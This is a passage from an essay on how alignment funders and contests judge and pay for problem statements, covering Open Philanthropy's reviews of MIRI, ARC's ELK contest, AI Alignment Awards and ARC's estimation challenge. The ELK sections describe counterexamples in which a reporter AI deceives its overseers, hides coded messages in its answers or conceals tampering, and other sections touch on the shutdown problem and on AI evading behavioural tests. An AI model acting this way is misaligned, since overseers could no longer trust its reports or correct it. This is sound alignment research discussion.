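| 27.5% (the average, if both are equally likely) | $5.5 million | 9% |
| 50% | $10 million | 5% |

If the project has a 10% chance of success, the grant buys an expected $100,000 of value in the first row and $1 million in the last. A funder who considers the shares in those two rows equally likely would expect $550,000 of value and should narrowly approve the grant.

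The range gets wider if the funder also estimates how much of alignment ELK accounts for. Christiano and colleagues suggest that ELK could be most of what is hard, but they don't give a figure. If the funder puts it between 10% and 50% of alignment, then ontology identification accounts for between 0.5% and 25%, a fifty-fold range.

The assumption that value is proportional to difficulty is doubtful. If ELK is only useful once somebody has solved all of it, solving one part has no value until the rest is done. The tenfold range also depends on what "difficulty" means. If it means the amount of work required, a part with 5% of the difficulty should take a tenth as long as a part with 50%, so a year's work solves the same share of ELK either way. The tenfold range then mostly disappears for a grant, which pays for a researcher's time, but remains for a prize, which pays for a finished solution.

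The authors were uncertain how much ontology identification matters, partly because they had only a rough idea of how to handle models that learn or plan internally. They said that without a clear picture of ontology identification, it was very hard to know whether that idea would work or whether there were other hard cases. So early work on the problem could also show how important it is.

This is a reason to begin with a small grant. A $50,000 study might, for example, reveal whether the share is 5% or 50%. Without the study, the funder pays $500,000 for an expected $550,000, an average gain of $50,000. With it, the funder rejects the project half the time and gains $500,000 the other half, an average of $250,000, or $200,000 after paying for the study. Real studies are never this conclusive, but even a fairly unreliable one could be worth funding when the range is so wide.

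### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of its grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed public record of a funder judging conceptual alignment research. MIRI is a non-profit that started in 2000 and moved to technical research in 2013. Nate Soares was running it in 2016.

MIRI's main research agenda sought general principles for how a reliable agent should reason. In its technical agenda, MIRI argued that foundational research could already make progress and would make it easier to build aligned systems later. It said that designing a reliable agent, one of its three broad challenges, raised the most questions that were tractable at the time.

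Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for recent work that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, and received five papers or results. Four were about logical uncertainty, which is how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that you could settle by calculation but haven't. For example, nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. A sensible estimate is about one in ten, but standard probability theory assigns a probability of either 0 or 1, because the digit is already fixed. The fifth piece of work was about systems that reason about systems like themselves.

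Four technical advisers assessed the work, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of the advisers was Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the ELK report. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and everyone involved in the decision then met for a day with the advisers. Few funders could afford this for a grant of $50,000. But the form that the advisers filled in, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), would be cheap to reuse. Its main questions were roughly these:

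- Is the obstacle to safe AI that this work addresses real and important?
- If it is, how far does the work overcome it?
- Are other approaches or people better placed to overcome it?
- How could the work most plausibly turn out to be relevant to future systems, or irrelevant?
- How promising is it compared with other work on safe AI?

Although Open Philanthropy wrote these questions for papers with results, they suit a problem statement almost unchanged.

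### What the reviewers objected to

The paper that most impressed the reviewers is about a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will do the same for its own successor, so the program has to reason about a system that proves things as it does. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The paper gets around this by adding axioms that allow a fixed number of layers of checking, and it includes a working implementation.

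An outside reviewer called the results an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the problem mattered because they expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and learned judgement, without proving theorems about their successors. One added that even a system that relied on proofs could probably avoid the difficulty by adding enough axioms in advance for any finite number of successors, so safe AI may not require solving the problem.

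Two advisers had the same doubts about the paper. One still rated it about as promising as other safety research, because all such research depends on guesses about how AI will develop. The other rated it less promising than usual.

Reviewers had more basic objections to *Inductive Coherence*, a paper on logical uncertainty. It describes a program that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as it computes for longer. The probabilities must settle in an orderly way, including along sequences of statements in which each implies the next. An outside reviewer asked why these were the right properties to want, and also noted that the running time was double-exponential. If that means 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, the program needs about four billion steps when n is 5 and more than 10³⁰⁰ when n is 10.

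One of the advisers asked whether a system with these properties would be safe. The paper's guarantees apply only after enough computation, so a system could meet them while claiming to be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it corrected itself later. A system that missed many patterns could still be safe if it knew how uncertain to be. The adviser had found both faults that a faithfulness check looks for, a loophole solution and an honest solution that would fail. The adviser also complained that the paper didn't mention safety and that MIRI's blog post about it didn't really explain the connection either. An author can avoid this complaint by including the reason for a problem in its statement.

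The adviser acknowledged that they had very possibly misunderstood the result. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts had responded. MIRI (2016) considered the criticisms generally reasonable and suggested that its explanations might be weak or that the importance of its results was hard to judge from the papers alone.

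MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, the unfavourable reviews were weak evidence, since a good paper would have received them too. But the software paper did impress people, so the reviewers could apparently recognise at least some good work.

### A grant despite the verdict

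Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It also tentatively concluded that MIRI's main agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's systems, led to very powerful AI within 20 years. They compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

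Open Philanthropy therefore rejected the option of giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, and said that it could have made a case for any yearly figure from nothing to $1.5 million. These were its main reasons for giving anything:

- It was unsure of its own assessment. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI.
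- It expected MIRI to bring more people into the field and to add to the variety of approaches.
- MIRI's research was fairly new and might improve.
- MIRI had played an important role in sharpening the value alignment problem, roughly the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people value, and had been writing about it in depth as early as 2001.
- MIRI's staff shared Open Philanthropy's values and had spent a great deal of time on the review.

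Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should get some money in recognition of its early work on the value alignment problem. This comes close to paying for a problem statement after it has proved useful. The recognition took about fifteen years, and Open Philanthropy doesn't say how much of the $500,000 was for this reason.

Open Philanthropy also said what would probably persuade it to renew the grant after two years. MIRI could argue more convincingly that its research was relevant, in a form that outsiders could assess more easily, or it could produce impressive results from a newer agenda based on machine learning, or offer some other new benefit.

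Open Philanthropy renewed the grant sooner than that. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The first of its two main reasons was that an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for reasoning under logical uncertainty. The second was that Open Philanthropy worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, because by then it had made several other grants in the area.

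In 2016, only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed the logical induction result, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. The 2017 review was therefore new evidence about the quality of the work. But it didn't make the case for relevance that Open Philanthropy had asked for, and Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after considering its advisers' opinions and arguments. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

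This was a defensible bet, since a small chance of something extremely valuable can be worth a few million dollars. But it suggests that a conceptual researcher may have more success with funders by persuading one highly respected outsider than by improving the argument for why the problem matters.

### What ARC received after the ELK report

Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center $265,000 for general support in March 2022, three months after ARC published the ELK report. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) records a second grant, of $1.25 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to ARC contains only these two.

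Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its grants to ARC are very short. For the March grant, it says that ARC develops alignment strategies that industry can adopt today and that will scale to future machine learning systems. The page for the November grant says much the same. Neither page mentions ELK or counterexamples, or discusses whether ARC's problem was the right one to work on.

Open Philanthropy may have had much more detailed reasons that it didn't publish. It knew the people involved. Christiano had been one of its technical advisers in 2016, and the ELK report especially thanks Holden Karnofsky, who was Open Philanthropy's executive director when it made the first MIRI grant. But outsiders can't tell whether the ELK report helped ARC get the money, so the grants are little use as evidence of what a good problem statement is worth. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient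 Giving, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support*.

### AISI's Alignment Project

Unlike with Open Philanthropy's grants, the funder of the Alignment Project, AISI, publishes problems of its own. It has divided its two broad goals into questions for particular disciplines, such as information theory, roughly ordered from the most theoretical to the most empirical. A mathematician can therefore go straight to the relevant questions. AISI also welcomes proposals on other problems and points applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

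AISI says it deliberately focused on areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". This is an argument about neglect, which is related to importance but not the same. A neglected problem gives a new researcher more room to make a difference, but people may be neglecting it because it doesn't matter. A funder who uses this argument also has to explain why the community is wrong.

Some questions on UK AISI's lists have much more detail than others. AISI warns readers not to treat this as a sign of importance, because the detail mostly reflects what its own teams and collaborators have worked on. Their work is also why many of the alignment questions are about debate and similar methods. The warning is useful, but applicants may still choose the most detailed questions because these are the easiest to write a proposal about.

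Under AISI's guidance for the first round, applicants began with an expression of interest, which included the 500-word statement of their own problem and up to five relevant pieces of the team's earlier work. AISI planned to announce its shortlist a week after the deadline. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with an expert research sponsor, who helped refine it. A separate panel made the final assessment, so sponsors didn't judge proposals they had helped write.

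The four weeks with a sponsor are probably the best part of this process for somebody with a rough problem, since a good sponsor can find loopholes in it before any funding is paid. The criteria suit problem statements less well. Assessors look for tangible outputs and for originality beyond small improvements on existing work. The ELK report might have scored poorly on originality, since its main contribution was precision. AISI also normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researcher has reported on agreed milestones. Someone who spends six months discovering that a question makes no sense may have trouble writing those reports, although the discovery could save other people years of work.

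### How the reasons compare

| Question | MIRI, 2016–17 | ARC, 2022 | Alignment Project, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement faithful? | Individual reviewers raised this; the funder's summary doesn't | No mention | The problem should be "well-defined"; no check for loopholes |
| Does it only narrow the question? | One reviewer asked why these properties were the right ones | No mention | No mention |
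| Is it tractable? | Limited progress so far | No mention | The plan must be realistic for the time and budget |
| Is it important? | Less potential than other research, tentatively | One sentence on ARC's aims | The project must fit AISI's priorities |
| What about the author? | Early work on value alignment, shared values, unusual views | No mention | Expertise and track record |

The MIRI reviewers asked better questions than those in the other two records, but their objections barely affected the outcome. Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's technical work unfavourably and justified the grant largely by MIRI's history and people. In 2017, a new review of one result strengthened the case for funding. At AISI, the author's record is part of one of five criteria, and others assess the project itself.

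It's reasonable to give weight to an author's record when few people can judge the work. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding qualified reviewers, so one paper got only one outside review. But records can mislead. Open Philanthropy thought Christiano's optimism about MIRI might come from a deeper understanding of the problem, but it might equally be that people who spend years on such problems already found them promising.

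Relying on track records also makes it harder for newcomers to get funding. Someone without earlier work could write an excellent problem statement and lose to a well-known researcher with a vague one. Funders could reduce this disadvantage by having two reviewers read the statement without the author's name and decide how much they would pay for it, before a third person considers the author's record. In a field this small, reviewers will sometimes guess who wrote it, but they would at least have to give reasons that refer to the text.

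If a funder wouldn't have made a grant for the problem statement alone, it should say so publicly. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016, at some risk of embarrassing itself and MIRI, and other funders can still use its account to check their own reasoning.

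## Paying for statements and offering prizes on them

A funder can pay someone to write a problem statement or pay for answers to an existing one. Almost all publicly documented payments are for answers. People in salaried jobs write most statements, so the cost of a statement is hard to find. One of the few public figures is the roughly 100 hours that Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report who didn't work for ARC, logged on it.

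### Has anyone paid for a statement?

No funder of alignment research seems to have offered money for a problem statement alone. The contest that AI Alignment Awards ran in 2022 and 2023 came closest. Entrants could win either by proposing a solution to the shutdown problem or by defining the problem "more rigorously or more empirically". The largest prize, $16,000, went to Thornley for theorems about the problem and a proposed solution. Soares, who judged the entry, praised it for splitting the problem into finer assumptions. It is unclear whether the theorems would have won without the solution.

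ARC has also set aside a little contest money for better problem statements. The ELK rules allowed prizes for entries that clarified the problem. ARC's 2026 contest on random networks runs on AIcrowd, a website for machine learning competitions. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* offers $500 to $5,000 for community contributions, which can include feedback on how the contest measures computation. In effect, ARC is paying outsiders to find faults in its problem statement, which costs far less than running a whole contest on a faulty one.

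A funder can also pay for work after it is done. Open Philanthropy did something like this in 2016, when it supported MIRI partly to recognize its early work on value alignment. Later, when it announced the winners of its AI Worldviews Contest, it gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its own views. But Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute, and an unknown author couldn't count on being noticed this way.

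### The rules of the ELK contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in January and February 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each entry to be a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had already described. An entry could qualify even if a new counterexample would defeat it, so it did not have to solve ELK.

Any entry that did this would win $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it hadn't considered that was promising enough or that took a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered, entries that came with a new counterexample, and useful clarifications.

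ARC had turned its known counterexamples into a list of features of an imaginary world. In that world, the dictionary from the AI's concepts to human ones can be as complicated as the breaker likes, and after the AI has tampered with the camera there may be no way to reveal it. Entrants had to handle all the features at once or argue that some of them couldn't occur together. ARC could also publish a counterexample to a popular idea during the contest, and later entries had to handle it too, so an idea that would have won in January might not have won in February.

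ARC kept the final decision for itself and acknowledged that its rules weren't fully precise. To make up for this, it invited people to email a rough outline and promised, time permitting, a reply such as "This might qualify" or "This definitely doesn't qualify". This was sensible, because entrants could find out how ARC understood the rules before spending a week on an idea.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also gave $11,000 to four people who had proposed ideas before the contest began. One recipient thought they would have been only half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the prize. They based this share on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and half the value if he comes second, so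 his average is a quarter. In a comment on ARC's list of first-round winners, the recipient said they believed ARC had done this. Viteri also won $10,000 in that round for his own proposal.

### What the contest paid for

By 14 January, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in prizes to eight people but names only seven. ARC reports that by the end of the contest it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The table leaves out the honourable mentions, and its second row comes from subtraction, counting each of the seven awards on the first-round list as one prize.

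| | Proposals | Prizes | Share that won | Prize money | Average prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 14 January | 30 | 7 | 23% | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| After 14 January | 167 | 25 | 15% | $180,000 | $7,200 |
| Whole contest | 197 | 32 | 16% | $250,000 | $7,800 |

Early entrants did better. Perhaps the keenest people entered first, or perhaps the bar rose when ARC's standards shifted. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

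The best-documented entrant is Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about the contest in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). He explained that it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, and warned that the problem was "pretty vaguely defined". He had almost no formal technical education and had never read a machine learning textbook, only an introductory guide to neural networks. He spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, including reading the report. His proposals would have won $15,000, but he couldn't accept the money because he was on ARC's board.

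This is good evidence that the ELK statement doesn't require much training in machine learning. It's weaker evidence about newcomers, because Karnofsky had talked about AI safety for years, often with Christiano, and had asked questions about a draft of the report. He also didn't think his proposals were substantive progress on alignment. He had wanted to understand the problem well enough to argue about its details, and felt he had.

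### The winning ideas

ARC sorted the winning ideas into six families and gave a counterexample for each. Its list credits 29 people or teams, counting Karnofsky twice because he appears under two ideas.

| Idea | ARC's counterexample | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state | The reporter hides a coded message in answers that nobody can check | 16 |
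| Penalise the reporter for reading too much of the predictor | It can take less reading to work out what people will believe than what happened | 6 |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that staying honest takes only a small change each time | The predictor starts to use a second way of thinking, and adding a human simulator for it is easier than adding a second dictionary | 3 |
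| Compress the predictor's state until it no longer reveals what people will believe | The compressor simulates the person itself and passes on the conclusions | 2 |
| Alter the predictor's state until the reporter changes one answer, then check that its other answers still make sense together | The reporter reads the alteration as an instruction about which story to tell | 1 |
| Penalise answers that jump when the world barely changes | The predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, where one "not" changes everything | 1 |

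The largest family of proposals shows how ARC applied its rule. A human simulator's answers give a second AI no information beyond what is in the footage, so an honest reporter's answers should be more useful to it.

ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could hide information in its wording. A reporter with two ways of phrasing each answer can hide a hundred bits in a hundred answers. ARC thought a reporter could nearly always do this, so it gave entries that had this flaw only an honourable mention.

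Better entries allowed only short answers and checked that they were consistent with each other. The reporter could still send a code by making up facts that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Banning irrelevant questions doesn't fully solve this. Whether somebody tampered with the camera is a relevant question, but the footage doesn't settle it, so the reporter can use its answer as part of the code. ARC gave these entries prizes because it decided that this counterexample needed an extra pessimistic assumption about the world.

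Whether an entry won a prize or an honourable mention therefore depended on ARC's opinion about which assumptions were new. ARC had the same problem with the second family, where one counterexample had "identical structure" to an old one but was not technically the same. ARC called the case a little ambiguous, and was relieved that most of those entries also contained something that needed a more complicated reply.

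### What entrants had to ask

The Alignment Research Center encouraged naive questions, and the comments under its *Prizes for ELK proposals* are a useful record of where a careful statement still confused people.

One group was confused by the robber in the vault story. The robber looks like an outside adversary, but the danger is an AI that fools its owners, so they wondered whether the AI was supposed to be working with the robber. They suggested replacing the vault with a "SmartFabricator", a machine that is meant to arrange carbon atoms into diamonds but might make a fake. The reply was that the two stories are basically the same, and that the vault's AI could put up the screen itself to hide that it had let somebody take the diamond. Another reader preferred the robber because the AI can either hide a theft or simply not mention one.

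Others asked whether ELK would be solved if computation were unlimited. It was a good question, since one of the report's counterexamples works only because people run out of computation. ARC guessed that helping people understand more still wouldn't be enough, though the counterexamples get weirder. It had emphasised limits on computation partly because they were the easiest way to explain what was wrong with such strategies. ARC didn't expect a very slow solution to be much easier to find than a fast one, but finding one sounded to it like major progress.

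The formal statement's limits on computation give a different impression, and a solver who followed them closely might have discarded a method that exceeded them but that ARC badly wanted to see. The person who asked suggested making this clear early on, which would have taken one sentence.

A third confusion was about what a solver may change. When somebody proposed rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people understand, the reply was that being competitive mainly meant leaving the predictor's training alone. Solvers had more freedom with the reporter. If training it cost about 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling that to 20% would be acceptable, which gives a rough idea of what "similar" cost means.

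Even the closing date was unclear at first, because ARC had said it might end the contest early. One reader said this made them much more hesitant to start. ARC then set a deadline of 10 February and later moved it to 15 February.

Most of these gaps would probably have come up if ten people had tried the problem for a weekend before ARC offered any money.

### Contests with other scoring rules

AI Alignment Awards had the loosest rule of the later contests. It accepted entries of up to 500 words on the shutdown problem and on goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. An early version of the rules gave 25% of the marks for understanding a core problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal addressed it and 25% for admitting the proposal's limitations. The organisers later replaced that document,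 so the judges may not have used those weights.

Some machine learning researchers criticised the prize. One calculated that the four judges had only one first-author paper between them at the field's top conferences. Another thought established researchers would be suspicious of the large sums, the subjective criteria and the choice of judges from one small community. The organisers replied that precise criteria would be better, other things being equal, but that nobody had yet defined the core problems of alignment well enough to write them.

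AI Alignment Awards gave final prizes to about 6% of submissions, with an average of $8,700. Of the $61,000 total, $39,000 went to the shutdown contest, which started from a 2015 paper with explicit conditions and theorems. The goal misgeneralisation contest had no such list of conditions, and its judges were less impressed. John Wentworth wrote that the proposal in its top entry wasn't particularly promising, although its author understood the problem unusually well. These results are only weak evidence that starting from explicit conditions matters, because different people commented on different entries.

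Maximilian Snyder's shutdown entry, which won $11,000, shows what a sharper statement can add. He proved that two reasonable conditions conflict:

- If two actions are equally likely to end in shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- If one action does better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

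| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 90% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent prefers A to B because A does better whether or not shutdown happens. It prefers B to C because they have the same chance of shutdown and B has the higher expected utility. It prefers C to D and D to A by the same two rules, so its preferences are cyclic. A judge can check this in a few minutes, and anyone who proposes a solution has to say which condition the solution gives up.

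The natural latents bounties used the strictest test, a mathematical proof. A natural latent is a hidden quantity that explains why two things are related and can be worked out from either of them. Two thermometers in a room agree because both depend on the room's temperature, and you can estimate that temperature from either one. In the strict version, each thing almost completely determines the hidden quantity. A looser version allows the hidden quantity to include some randomness of its own. In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell conjectured that wherever a loose natural latent exists to within some error, a strict one exists to within a comparable error.

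The *$500 Bounty Problem* offered money for settling this question. One reader restated the question to check it, and worked out that it needs the word "comparable" because a strict latent always exists if the error can be much bigger, which leaves nothing to prove. For a related bounty, the organisers had to add a definition of "approximately deterministic function" after the same confusion about the term came up twice.

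After about four months, Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty by publishing their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy, who had been about to try for the money, studied the proof instead. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, then spent several days making sure. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the step, and published a new proof in August 2026. Finding the flaw was probably worth more than $500 to them, but the bounty had already closed.

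ARC's 2026 contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, comes from the same research as the matching sampling principle. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, entrants get the weights of a random network and a fixed compute budget, and have to predict the average output of each neuron. A program scores the predictions, so nobody has to interpret an argument. AIcrowd's safety reason for avoiding brute force is that running a very capable AI on many inputs may reveal little, because the AI is unlikely to fall for a test designed to tempt it into misbehaving.

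*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), promised at least $100,000 after a warm-up round. One entrant, jamesrahenry, puts the prizes at $50,000 for the first phase and $100,000 for the second. Scores don't show whether a method is mechanistic or relies on clever sampling, so ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* sets aside $10,000 and $20,000 in the two phases for the method that ARC thinks most improves understanding. ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code from a language model. About a fifth of the money depends on human judgement, and using the automatic score for the rest limits the harm if that judgement is poor.

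An early trial version of the automatic scoring system rejected entries that used much less computation than the limit allowed, until the organisers fixed it. They have promised to rescore every earlier first-phase entry if they make major changes to how they count computation. This is fairer than the ELK contest, where later entrants could face a longer list of counterexamples. ARC doesn't appear to have announced final results as of early October 2026, but one entrant has published notes on 69 approaches that didn't work, with the measurements that ruled them out.

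### Choosing how to pay

Prizes work best when entrants can tell whether they have won before they enter. The estimation challenge comes close to this. In the ELK contest, entrants had to email ARC to find out, and Mark Xu, one of ARC's two researchers, handled all the reviews. Spending an hour on each of the 197 proposals would have taken him about five weeks of full-time work. An earlier and more general contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran into the same limit. Its four rounds between 2017 and 2019 drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and its organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time.

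Prizes also shift the risk to entrants. The average ELK entry earned about $1,400, including honourable mentions, which is $46 an hour for someone who spent 30 hours on it. But 72% of entries earned nothing. That risk is acceptable for a few weekends of work, and many people will enter for fun or to get noticed. Someone who needs a year for a problem usually can't afford that risk, so a grant makes more sense.

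Small bounties are better for attracting attention than for paying for work. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on their conjecture. At an assumed $10,000 a month each, their attempt cost about 160 times the $500 bounty. A bounty that size can still be worth offering, because somebody might already know the answer and because it shows readers which question the authors care about most.

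Prizes don't suit the writing of problem statements. Statements are easy to produce, so a prize for the best new one would draw many entries, and a judge would have to check each for faithfulness with no agreed test. A grant is the obvious choice, and a few months' salary should be enough for a first version.

The funder could then spend a little more on finding faults in the statement. ARC's payments for feedback are a good model, and $500 to $5,000 for each serious loophole would be cheap compared with a contest. It's best to pay for reports of loopholes before offering prizes for answers, because entrants who find a loophole have a reason to use it instead of reporting it.

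Paying for the statement itself is fairest after other people have used it, because its value isn't clear before then. After two years, a funder could check whether anyone outside the author's group had worked on the problem, and whether the author had fixed the faults people found. But authors need income during those two years, and they may reasonably doubt that the money will ever come. A grant for the writing, with the criteria for a later bonus in the same agreement, would deal with both problems.

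### What a contest result says about the statement

A large number of entries mostly shows that people noticed the contest and liked the prizes. It is more informative when strangers independently produce the same ideas, as the ELK entrants did. More than half of the credits on ARC's list of winners are for one family of proposals.

The share of entries that win doesn't measure how hard or how clear a problem is, because the organiser decides what is good enough to win. ARC gave prizes to 16% of entries and AI Alignment Awards to 6%, but their judges used different rules. It is also unclear what to conclude when nobody wins the top prize. ELK might be very hard, impossible, or too vague for anyone to show that they had solved it.

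Contests are especially poor tests of faithfulness. Entrants have a financial reason to accept the statement as written, and people who think it describes the wrong problem usually won't enter. In the ELK contest, ARC both wrote the problem and judged the entries, so an entry that fit ARC's idea of the problem would win even if that idea was mistaken.

Contests can be good at finding researchers, which was one of ARC's main aims. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 and shared another $5,000 in the first round. He later worked on ARC's research and answered questions about its conjecture, though he might have joined anyway. Thane Ruthenis won an ELK prize, then $11,000 from AI Alignment Awards for the goal misgeneralisation entry that Wentworth said showed an unusually strong grasp of the problem. A funder may value finding such people even if the problem statement turns out to be flawed.

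An organiser could learn much more about the statement by asking a second person to judge a sample of entries without seeing the first verdicts. The two judges have to agree well above chance, since judges who each picked 16% of entries at random would still agree on about 73% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. If they agree on 95%, the statement is probably precise, but if they agree on 75%, the entrants have been guessing what the judge wanted, and the author should rewrite the success condition before offering any more prizes.
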